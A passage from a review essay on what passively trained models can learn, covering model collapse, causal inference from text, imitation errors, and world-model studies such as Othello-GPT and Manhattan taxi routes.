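After about 15 moves, most positions occur only once in the data, so the model cannot simply count votes for each position. It has to treat similar positions alike, which the proof does not cover. The test games therefore often contained new positions, but the rules and the task were the same as in training, and the model interacted with an opponent only after training had ended. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the models removed errors. They say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

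### Questions that none of the sources could answer

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extend the idea to facts. They built a network of facts about invented people, places and things, which no model could know from earlier training, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong in different ways, a model trained on paragraphs from 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly.

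That works only if the errors are independent, and people often share misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can overcome these misconceptions if people write mostly about what they know. In their experiments, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, but the model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they kept to their own subjects. A common myth about tax law would then do little harm if tax lawyers wrote most of the text about tax. It is far from clear that a web corpus meets this condition, since myths are popular partly because many people repeat them.

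The last experiment by Abreu and colleagues is close to the test needed for the information premise, because the corpus implied the answers without stating them. Suppose one expert knows who employs Ada and another knows where that company has its head office. Neither knows which city Ada's employer is based in, but someone who reads both can work it out. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights on the single facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step facts, each known to a single expert. They then asked it two-step questions that no single expert could answer.

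| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple patterns, such as the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Model answering directly | 34% |
| Same, after training on more varied wording | 37% |
| Model writing out the intermediate step first | over 60% |

The model knew nearly all the single facts, but when it answered directly, it missed most of what its corpus implied. It still beat the baseline on combinations absent from the training data, despite being a passive learner. Writing out the intermediate step nearly doubled its score without adding any facts about the invented world. This counts against the general claim that a model cannot extract more from a corpus than was put into it.

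### Training on a model's own output

Even if a model can work out things that its corpus never states, Zenil and colleagues point out that a series of successors, each trained simply to imitate the one before, has no tendency to improve. A successor trained to predict a model's text achieves the lowest possible loss when it is an exact copy of that model. Training a successor on only a chess model's most likely moves would pass on the benefit of the vote, but a second vote would add nothing, because only one opinion would be left.

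With finite samples, the copy is also imperfect. If you draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable), and repeat the process with each new curve, the variance shrinks on average. This happens because maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. For a sample of n numbers, the estimate is on average (n − 1)/n of the true variance, or 0.99 when n = 100. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

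Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analyse a version that corrects this bias by dividing by n − 1. The expected variance then stays constant, yet the variance in each run still shrinks towards zero. The same thing happens when a number is repeatedly multiplied by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chances. The average across runs stays the same, but one step of each kind leaves only 0.75 of the number. A few runs with very large values keep the average constant while almost all the others shrink.

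*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose information about the original data, starting with rare cases. Suresh and colleagues show that in a simple model of word frequencies, a word that occurs λ times in the original corpus survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word that occurs 100 times will almost certainly survive ten generations, but for a word that occurs once the lower bound is only about 10%. They also find that a bell curve, refitted in each generation to n samples from the previous one, takes roughly n generations to collapse, so collapse could be slow when the samples are very large.

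### Keeping the old data and letting in new data

These calculations assume that each generation discards all earlier data, which developers need not do. Zenil and colleagues review several studies and report that collapse can occur when synthetic data replace the original data, but that keeping the original data and adding to them can prevent it. They also calculate how little outside data may be enough. Each new model is a mixture of the true distribution, with weight α, and the previous model, with weight 1 − α. If α is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the error after t generations is 1/(t + 1) of the original error, which tends to zero. If α is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, α shrinks too fast, and the error never falls below half its original size. The calculation ignores sampling noise, so in practice the samples would also have to grow.

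Zenil and colleagues correct two claims that they call too strong. The first is that the share of outside data must stay above some fixed minimum in every generation. The second is that a learner can escape the data-processing inequality by preferring short programs as explanations. This preference may help the learner find what its data imply with less computation, but it does not change the limit on what they imply.

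They also compared closed and open loops in an experiment with 11,250 simple rules that each generate a sequence of zeros and ones. The learner saw the first eight digits of a sequence and had 14 rounds to work out the rule. In the closed loop, it added its own prediction to the evidence in each round. It stayed perfectly consistent with everything it had accepted, but predicted later digits with 53.8% accuracy, barely better than chance. In the open loop, an outside source revealed one true digit per round, and accuracy rose to 99.0% when the digit's position was random and 100% when the learner asked about the position where it was most uncertain.

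The data-processing inequality predicts the closed loop's failure. Identifying one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits, and eight digits can supply at most eight bits. The other two loops succeeded because they received new data, and most of the benefit did not require the learner to choose that data. With random positions, the learner identified the exact rule in 87.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% in the closed loop. Letting it choose the positions raised this to 100% and cut the average number of rounds from about seven to five.

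## Can cause and effect be learned by observation alone?

The causation premise, that records do not show the effects of an intervention, usually comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. A question about seeing is how often people who take a drug recover. A question about doing is how often people would recover if doctors gave the drug to everyone. These two answers can differ, for example if healthier people are more likely to ask for the drug. A question about imagining is whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

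Pearl argued in 2018 that a system that only fits patterns in its data stays at the level of seeing, whatever quantity its training optimises. Suppose a log records two switches on a machine, X and Y. Each is at 1 half the time, and they agree 80% of the time, so both are at 1 in 40% of the rows. If X drives Y, then forcing X to 1 puts Y at 1 with a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If Y drives X, or a hidden part drives both, forcing X has no effect on Y, which stays at 1 with a probability of 0.5. All three machines produce the same log, so a model that predicts the log as well as possible still has no basis for choosing between 0.8 and 0.5, however long the log is.

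Experiments don't settle every question about imagining either. Suppose a trial finds that 80% of patients recover with a drug and 20% recover without it. Perhaps 80% of patients recover only with the drug and 20% only without it, in which case everyone who took the drug and recovered did so because of it. Or perhaps 60% recover only with the drug, 20% always recover and 20% never do. The trial would have the same result, but a quarter of those who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

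In special cases, observation reveals which of two variables causes the other. Suppose Y is a fixed multiple of X plus random noise, and the noise has the same variance as X. Y then has a higher variance than X, because the noise alone varies as much as X and the multiple of X adds further variation. The variable with the lower variance is therefore the cause. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) mention this kind of exception in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. But the learner cannot confirm by observation alone that the noise and X have equal variance, so it has to assume this, and the assumption acts as an inductive bias.

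### Reading about other people's experiments

The main reply to Pearl is that a text corpus also records interventions. If a web page reports that somebody set X to 1 a hundred times and that Y was also 1 on 79 of those occasions, a reader can be confident that X affects Y, since otherwise Y would have been 1 about 50 times. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data remain experimental even for someone who only reads about the experiment.

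*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes a similar argument about scientific writing, and cites a study in which GPT-4 did much better than chance at identifying which of two variables caused the other. GPT-4 may simply have recalled the answers. Some critics argue that language models recite causal facts from their training data and will not generalise to new ones.

To rule out recall, Lampinen and colleagues used artificial systems of five variables, A to E, and held one causal link out of the training data. Each episode used a new causal graph, specifying which variables affected which others and how strongly. An affected variable was a weighted sum of one or two others plus noise, passed through a simple non-linear function. The agent had five steps to experiment, and in each it could set one variable to 4 or −4 and see how the others responded. It then received a goal, such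 as making E as large as possible, and had to choose the best intervention.

Lampinen and colleagues wrote an expert program that intervened on each variable in turn, worked out the causal graph and took the best action. They then trained a neural network to predict the expert's actions from recordings, a method known as behavioural cloning. The recordings covered 1,277 graph structures. Variable D never affected variable E in these graphs, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated because a third variable affected both. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E.

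The agent still earned close to the best possible reward. Simple rules can also earn a good deal, so Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with those of four baselines:

- repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of the goal variable;
- picking the intervention that had changed the goal variable most, and reversing its sign if the change was downwards;
- picking the variable with the strongest statistical relationship to the goal;
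- doing the same after controlling for the other variables.

The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more closely than they matched any of these baselines. It had learned something about using experimental results that carried over to a link it had never seen.

The test graphs were new combinations of familiar parts, and effects added up by the same rule as in training. The agent's weights came entirely from recordings, but it interacted with the system during the test. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the experimental phase, or let the agent only watch the variables, it did much worse, even on graphs of the kind it had trained on. Pearl's point therefore held for each new graph, since the agent had to intervene to find out how the graph worked. But it had learned how to experiment, and how to use the results, without intervening during training.

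In a version with ten variables, five of them irrelevant, a cue showed the agent which ones mattered. It learned to experiment only on those, including in sets it had not seen before. With 428 graph structures in the recordings instead of 1,277, the agent generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly. When the training graphs were linear and the test graphs were not, it still earned over 75% of the best possible reward.

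### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also used a harder game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one of these properties, but it isn't told which one. It can first use a magic wand to change objects and test which property matters. Agents learned this game much better from recordings if they also had to predict short explanations, such as a statement that the object was correct because its shape was unique.

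One variant repeated the switch problem. In the training data, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. When a different object was unique in each property, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and agents trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations supplied the information missing from the observations. A web corpus is full of explanations, but many of them are wrong, and an agent trained this way would presumably follow a wrong one just as readily.

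The last experiment used Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion weights. Its prompt contained four worked episodes of a text version of the game, in which only two of the three properties mattered. The model then played an episode in which the third property mattered. It generalised to the new property, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. For each condition, Lampinen and colleagues had tested ten prompts on new episodes with the two familiar properties and chosen the best, so a typical prompt might have done worse. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, the model did much worse if texture was the new property.

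Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. Few scientists work under the conditions they tested, in which the causal graphs were small and had no feedback loops, and the agent could set any variable and had only a few possible actions.

### People and newer models as experimenters

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on people and six later language models. The player can place any combination of four objects on a machine, which switches on in response to certain special objects. Depending on the rule, the machine needs either any one of the special objects or all of them. The player has to identify both the special objects and the rule, which gives 2⁴ × 2 = 32 possible answers. The table shows how often players got both right.

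| Player choosing its own tests | Machine needs all | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Samiei and colleagues stress that models did worse than the best people when the machine needed all the special objects, but they defined the best people as those who got everything right. GPT-5 beat the average adult. These models had further training after next-word prediction, so the results do not show what a passive learner can do. All six models could run the same tests, yet their scores ranged from 4% to 92%, so being able to intervene is not enough to do well.

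People seem to make better use of evidence they have chosen themselves. Some human participants only watched another person's tests and outcomes, so they saw the same evidence as the person choosing the tests. When the machine needed all the special objects, 45% of these observers identified the objects correctly, compared with 69% of the people who chose the tests. Pearl's argument cannot explain this difference, because both groups saw the same interventions. Samiei and colleagues say that language models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but they describe no condition in which a model only watched, so their study cannot measure whether models gain from choosing.

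Choosing which data to collect can also improve the evidence. *Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning* (2025) compares two ways of learning how a computer system responds to changes in its settings. Models fitted to passively collected data remained inaccurate because the data covered only part of the system's operating range, while models fitted to interventions that the learning algorithm selected across the whole range kept improving. A passive learner would also have benefited from the broader data if someone else had collected it.

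### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

The expert in Lampinen and colleagues' graphs had to work out each graph from experiments whose results the agent could also see. But recordings of human experts often leave out what the expert knew, and imitation can then go wrong in a way that more recordings will not fix. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that include the expert's choices and their outcomes, but not what the expert knew.

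The model predicts these recordings as well as possible. In them, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model then opens box 1 by its own choice, it will predict a prize with certainty, because the expert always found one there after opening box 1. The correct probability is 1/2, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of where the prize is. In Pearl's notation, P(prize | expert opened box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion and conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

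A second example shows how the mistake can persist despite bad results. A gambler has five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A fallible expert picks the best machine with a probability of 0.6 and each of the others with a probability of 0.1. Suppose a model trained on the expert's play tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss makes machine 3 three times less likely to be the best, relative to any other machine. But if the model treats its own choice as an expert's, that choice makes machine 3 six times more likely to be the best. Its confidence in machine 3 therefore rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after a loss, when it should fall to 1/13. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of this kind of model, two of which settled on the wrong machine. In all three runs of a model that treated its past choices as interventions, the model came to favour the best machine.

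The correction requires knowing the causal direction, which the recordings may not show. If opening a box determined what was inside, the model would be right to expect a prize. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts and an expert then says what they would have done in the same situation. Fixed recordings cannot fully replace this, because once the model departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a case in which the prize was elsewhere. The problem disappears if the observations reveal what the expert knew, and it may be negligible if they reveal most of it.

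A chatbot's earlier words are also its actions. If it invents a menu item and later reads its answer back, it can take the item as a fact about the menu. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when they gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation history, the models went on to make more mistakes, and larger models were no less affected. One possible reason is that, in ordinary text, a writer who has made mistakes will probably make more. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, but developers usually train such models with reinforcement learning, so this does not show that a passive learner could avoid it.

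The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that when models from the same family only had to add 1 to a written counter, the counter stayed accurate in conditions where the running total had failed.

### Compounding error

Imitation can fail even when the expert has no hidden knowledge. Suppose a model learns to steer from recordings of a good driver who never leaves the middle of the road. If it drifts towards the edge, it is in a situation the recordings do not cover, so it may make another mistake and drift further.

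*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives worst-case bounds for this effect. Let ε be the learner's error rate in situations the expert would meet, and let the loss at each step be at most 1. Over T steps, a passive imitator's total loss can exceed the expert's by up to εT². With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this bound is 100, the loss if every step went wrong. The bound is loose at these values, because even if the first mistake ruined every later step, the expected number of bad steps would be about 37. An exact formula for an example cited in the paper gives about 29. But when ε is very small, the worst-case extra loss does grow with the square of T.

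Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act during training. An expert labels the situations the learner reaches with the right actions, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. The bound becomes uεT, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. If u = 1, the cost in the example is at most 1 instead of 100. This comparison slightly favours DAgger, because ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, which may be harder to keep at 1%. If a mistake is irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and interaction then has no guaranteed benefit.

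Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of this gap comes from how researchers trained and analysed the passive learner. Suppose the learner has n recordings and chooses among N possible policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The older analysis gives an error rate of about ln N/n per step. For ln N = 10 and n = 1,000, this is again 0.01, so the bound on the expected number of ruined steps in a 100-step episode is about 100. Foster and colleagues instead train with the logarithmic penalty that language models also use, and bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. This bound is also about 0.01, ignoring constant factors. Even if a departure ruins all 100 steps, the expected number of ruined steps is therefore at most about 1.

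The result requires that the expert's policy is one of the N, that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner uses the same rule at every step. Under these conditions, interaction cannot improve the worst-case guarantee unless one assumes more about the policies. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the number of steps, although it need not if mistakes are easy to correct. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, passive learners fell no further behind the expert as episodes got longer. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, for instance when the best rule changes from step to step.

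None of this solves the problem of the two boxes. Ortega and colleagues note that if the expert has hidden knowledge, the bias remains no matter how flexible the model is or how many recordings it has.

### What a general agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask in *General agents contain world models* what an agent must have learned if it can achieve a wide range of goals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which the effects of actions do not change over time and every state is reachable from every other. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions, doesn't act at random, and achieves every goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best achievable.

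Under these assumptions, an observer can recover a world model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. The observer lets it choose between two goals: pushing the door 100 times and opening it at most k times, or pushing it 100 times and opening it more than k times. A good agent picks whichever is more likely, so it switches from the second to the first when k is around 70, and the switching point reveals the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n > 1, this kind of method estimates any such probability p with an error of at most

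√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent that only pursues immediate goals need not have a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below 1/2.

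The theorem does not require the agent to have learned by interacting. Richens and colleagues trained their agent on a log of random actions in an environment with 20 states, so it was a passive learner in the sense used here. They still recovered its world model with a low average error, although the agent failed completely at some goals. The log was informative because it recorded interventions. Even a perfect model of this kind can leave some causal questions open. If X and Y change at the same moment, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next are almost always compatible with either one causing the other.

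Richens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents will need to do some of their learning while they act (online learning). They argue that the real world is too complex and unpredictable, and the available data too limited and confounded, for an agent to learn an accurate model of every domain in advance. Without such a model, an agent has no guarantee of success on long tasks. The theorem does not cover how much data people can collect beforehand, so this conclusion depends on a judgement about that. It is more convincing for an agent that trades in a market, where competitors react to what it does, than for a robot that handles the same few parts every day.

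## How do models generalise when every training example is known?

Richens and colleagues could check their agent's world model because they had built its environment. With the same control over a training set, researchers can hold back one kind of case and know exactly what is new in a test. Most models in these experiments are small, and nearly all are passive learners. They usually handle new combinations of familiar parts if their training data were varied enough. They do worse when a new task depends on the rule behind the data, and worst when the inputs lie outside the range they trained on.

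### An opening that no training game contained

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, which may have changed several times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model was given only the names of the squares in the order they were played, without the board or the rules. In new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

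To test whether the model had memorised common sequences, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. The sequences were new, but the squares and rules were the same as in training, much as in Lampinen and colleagues' causal graphs with a missing link. The boards were not all new, because different sequences can lead to the same position.

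The error rate also makes the model look slightly more reliable than it is, because it counts only the model's top choice at each move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. If the model sampled its moves from these probabilities, it would play illegal moves more often than it does when it always plays its top choice.

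A second model, trained on about 112,000 games from human championships, chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time. When Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, it failed immediately, while the model trained on random games played on almost perfectly. Experts avoid bad moves, so their games leave out most of the positions that follow one. The championship set was also less than a hundredth the size of the random one. Either difference could explain the results, and the comparison does not separate them.

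### Reading the board from the model's activations

A model can choose legal moves without keeping track of the board, so Li and colleagues looked at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a game. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the activations. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes trained on the activations of an untrained network.

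A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then checked whether the model's predicted moves changed to match. They included 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce. On these, the model's predictions contained an average of 0.06 errors after the edit, compared with the 2.59 expected if the edit had no effect. The model could therefore apply what it had learned to boards that could not have appeared in its training data. The test was slightly artificial, because the researchers created these boards by editing the activations directly rather than by giving the model a sequence of moves.

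Li and colleagues found that linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, did badly at telling black from white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear probe is 74.5% accurate when it classifies squares as black, white or empty, but 98.6% accurate when it classifies them as mine, theirs or empty.

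The best reason for caution comes from a much smaller model. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained versions of Othello-GPT with one to eight layers. Even with one layer, the model played legal moves about 95% of the time and a probe could read the board from its activations. But the one-layer model did not use this information to choose its moves, whereas a four-layer version did. Finding a board inside a model is therefore weak evidence unless editing the board also changes what the model does.

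Bender and Koller's example of a model that learns from Java programs also has a rough counterpart. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Charles Jin trained a language model on simple programs that steer a virtual robot. Unlike the corpus that Bender and Koller imagined, Jin's included the programs' inputs and outputs, so it showed what the programs did. About three-quarters of the way through training, the model wrote correct programs for more than 90% of prompts, and a probe could extract the robot's direction from the model's activations. To check that the probe was not computing the direction itself, Jin changed the meaning of the instructions. The probe did not adapt, which suggests that the model was tracking the robot.

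### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also trained models on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training data contained only the routes. Some models trained on shortest routes between two points, some on shortest routes after random changes to the length of each street, and some on random drives.

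The models generalised well to pairs of starting point and destination that were absent from training. They produced a valid route for 96% to 99% of these pairs, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then forced the models to make detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it rated least likely, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows how many routes were still valid.

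| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random drives | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest routes in the training data had about 38 turns on average, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides would include one. About a third of rides in the 1% column failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a ride fail.

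A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so these models, like the imitator of the good driver, had no examples of recovering from one. Random drives contain many wrong turns. The random-drive model was larger than the shortest-route model and had more data, but size alone cannot explain its advantage, because the model in the middle row was just as large and failed as badly as the small one.

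Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-drive model's routes, using real streets wherever the routes allowed. The map still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They drew another map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, and it looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't explain the flaws in the model's map. They concluded that the model was far from having recovered the true map.

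### A good map and a poor sense of position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute this conclusion. They examined the activations of the random-drive model and found a highly accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell this from the activations at least 90% of the time. They could also edit the activations to make the model choose its next turn as if the taxi were somewhere else. In 200 test scenes, each with a different intersection next to the destination, this edit produced the correct turn 93% of the time, compared with 8% for edits using a random intersection.

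On their account, the model fails because it loses track of the taxi's position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their signals overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can dominate, and the model makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

This happened most often when the taxi had already made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of all situations on ordinary rides but 5.4% in the test that produced the strange map. The training data included both long drives and distant destinations, but rarely together. A model that has learned the right map can therefore still make mistakes when familiar conditions appear in a new combination.

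Beckmann and colleagues checked their explanation by strengthening the signal for the taxi's true position after each move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate with frequent detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation but doesn't account for the more than a quarter of detour rides that still failed. The fix also requires someone outside the model to know where the taxi is.

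The objection applies only to the model trained on random drives. In the model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position at only 12.7% of intersections, so Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for that model.

Architecture also mattered. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) used a narrow but deep model with 88 million weights. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a model of this shape trained on random drives completed 77.5% of the detour rides, beating a model with 1.5 billion weights.

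### When variety makes the rule easier than the shortcut

The taxi experiments suggest that varied data help, but the training sets differed in several ways. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied one thing at a time. Their models saw one example of a pattern, made of arbitrary symbols, and had to complete a second example of the same pattern. With words instead of symbols, a model that saw "cup pen cup" should continue "fox ink" with "fox", because the third word repeats the first. If it saw "cup pen pen", it should continue with "ink".

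A model can solve this for any words by comparing them. But suppose that during training "cup" and "fox" appear only in the first role and "pen" and "ink" only in the second. The model can then use a shortcut: if the third word is one that belongs in the first role, repeat the fourth word, and otherwise repeat the fifth. This gets every training example right without comparing any words.

To find out which solution a model had learned, Li and Webb swapped the symbols' roles in the test. After "pen cup pen", the correct continuation of "ink fox" is "ink", but the shortcut gives "fox". When every symbol had kept one role throughout training, models with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed this test, but models with a much larger vocabulary passed.

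In the second result, both solutions fitted the training data equally well, so the learner's inductive bias decided between them. The size of the vocabulary seems to have determined which one it learned. A shortcut has to store the role of every symbol, which is easy for 100 symbols and harder for 10,000, while a rule about repetition is the same length for any vocabulary.

Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside the models. They changed the activations at the third symbol from the average for one pattern to the average for the other, and counted how often the model switched to the other pattern's answer. The more often it switched, the more the model seemed to rely on an abstract representation of the pattern. The table gives the results for models whose symbols could take either role.

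| Training data | Switched to the other pattern's answer |
|---|---|
| 200 examples, 10,000 symbols | about 0% |
| 100,000 examples, 10,000 symbols | 100% |
| 50 symbols, two patterns | 0% |
| 100 symbols, two patterns | 5% |
| 100 symbols, ten patterns | 95% |
| 500 symbols or more, two patterns | close to 100% |

Most of these measurements were taken when a model first reached 95% accuracy on ordinary tests. Two equally accurate models could therefore have learned very different things. With only 50 or 100 symbols, models also developed the abstract representation, but only long after reaching 95% accuracy, so a researcher who stopped training early would have concluded that they could not learn it.

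The architecture made surprisingly little difference. Li and Webb removed several features that are supposed to help transformers, the usual architecture for language models, handle symbols. They then tried a plain network without attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to compare words with each other. The plain network still learned the abstract representation in all five runs.

The experiment used small models and one very simple kind of problem. The models worked out the pattern in a similar way to what researchers have found in large language models, but applied it differently. Still, the experiment gives a specific reason to distrust failures by models trained on very uniform data.

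One such failure, reported in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), has had a lot of attention. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on puzzles that involved transforming short strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and another rotated the string by one position. The models learned to write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning.

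The models were essentially perfect on familiar combinations of operations and almost always wrong on new ones. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on shorter and longer strings, and changing the prompt format reduced accuracy. A little extra training on the new kind of problem quickly improved accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down when the task, length or format changes.

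The experiment shows that writing out steps doesn't guarantee generalisation, even though it helped in Abreu and colleagues' test. It is much weaker evidence about large language models, because the models were tiny and a training set with two operations and one string length does hardly anything to favour learning a general procedure. Li and Webb's models also needed variety before they learned the pattern. A stronger test would keep the same held-out combinations but train on more operations and lengths.

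### Right orbits, wrong forces

A model can predict new cases correctly without having learned the law that produced them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a model with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data had an R² above 0.9999. Kepler could make roughly this kind of prediction. Newton's law of gravitation can also be used to calculate other things, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet.

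Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the model further to predict forces. When they gave it 1% of the true forces for orbits in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one set of solar systems, the program instead found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). It found a different nonsensical formula for each of the five sets.

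A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law, but the comparison does not look entirely fair. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, because a planet twice as heavy is subject to twice the pull but also needs twice the force to accelerate. The orbits therefore contain almost no information about the planet's mass, which is one of the two masses in the formula.

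The sun's slight wobble could in principle reveal the planet's missing mass, but the model received positions rounded to about 0.014 times the Earth-sun distance, and Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 times that distance. No learner could reliably have worked out the force on an unfamiliar planet from such data. The planet's acceleration would have been a better test, since it depends only on the sun's mass and the planet's distance from the sun.

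The objection matters less for the test on our own solar system, because the 1% of true forces could have shown the model how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. Vafa and colleagues also ran a broader test with 100 small datasets, in which the right answers depended on masses, positions and velocities together. The model often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones. It seems to have learned something that predicts orbits but doesn't help much with other questions about them.

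They cite earlier work in which a network did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data, after researchers built Newton's laws of motion into it. As with Ziyin and colleagues' sine waves, people had supplied part of the answer in the network's design.

A test using Othello avoids the problem of the missing mass, because the moves determine the board completely. Vafa and colleagues labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained models on a few labelled games and checked whether the models gave the same label to games that led to the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.703 if it had first trained on ordinary games and 0.708 if it had not. Training on ordinary games first improved the scores of four other architectures, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart.

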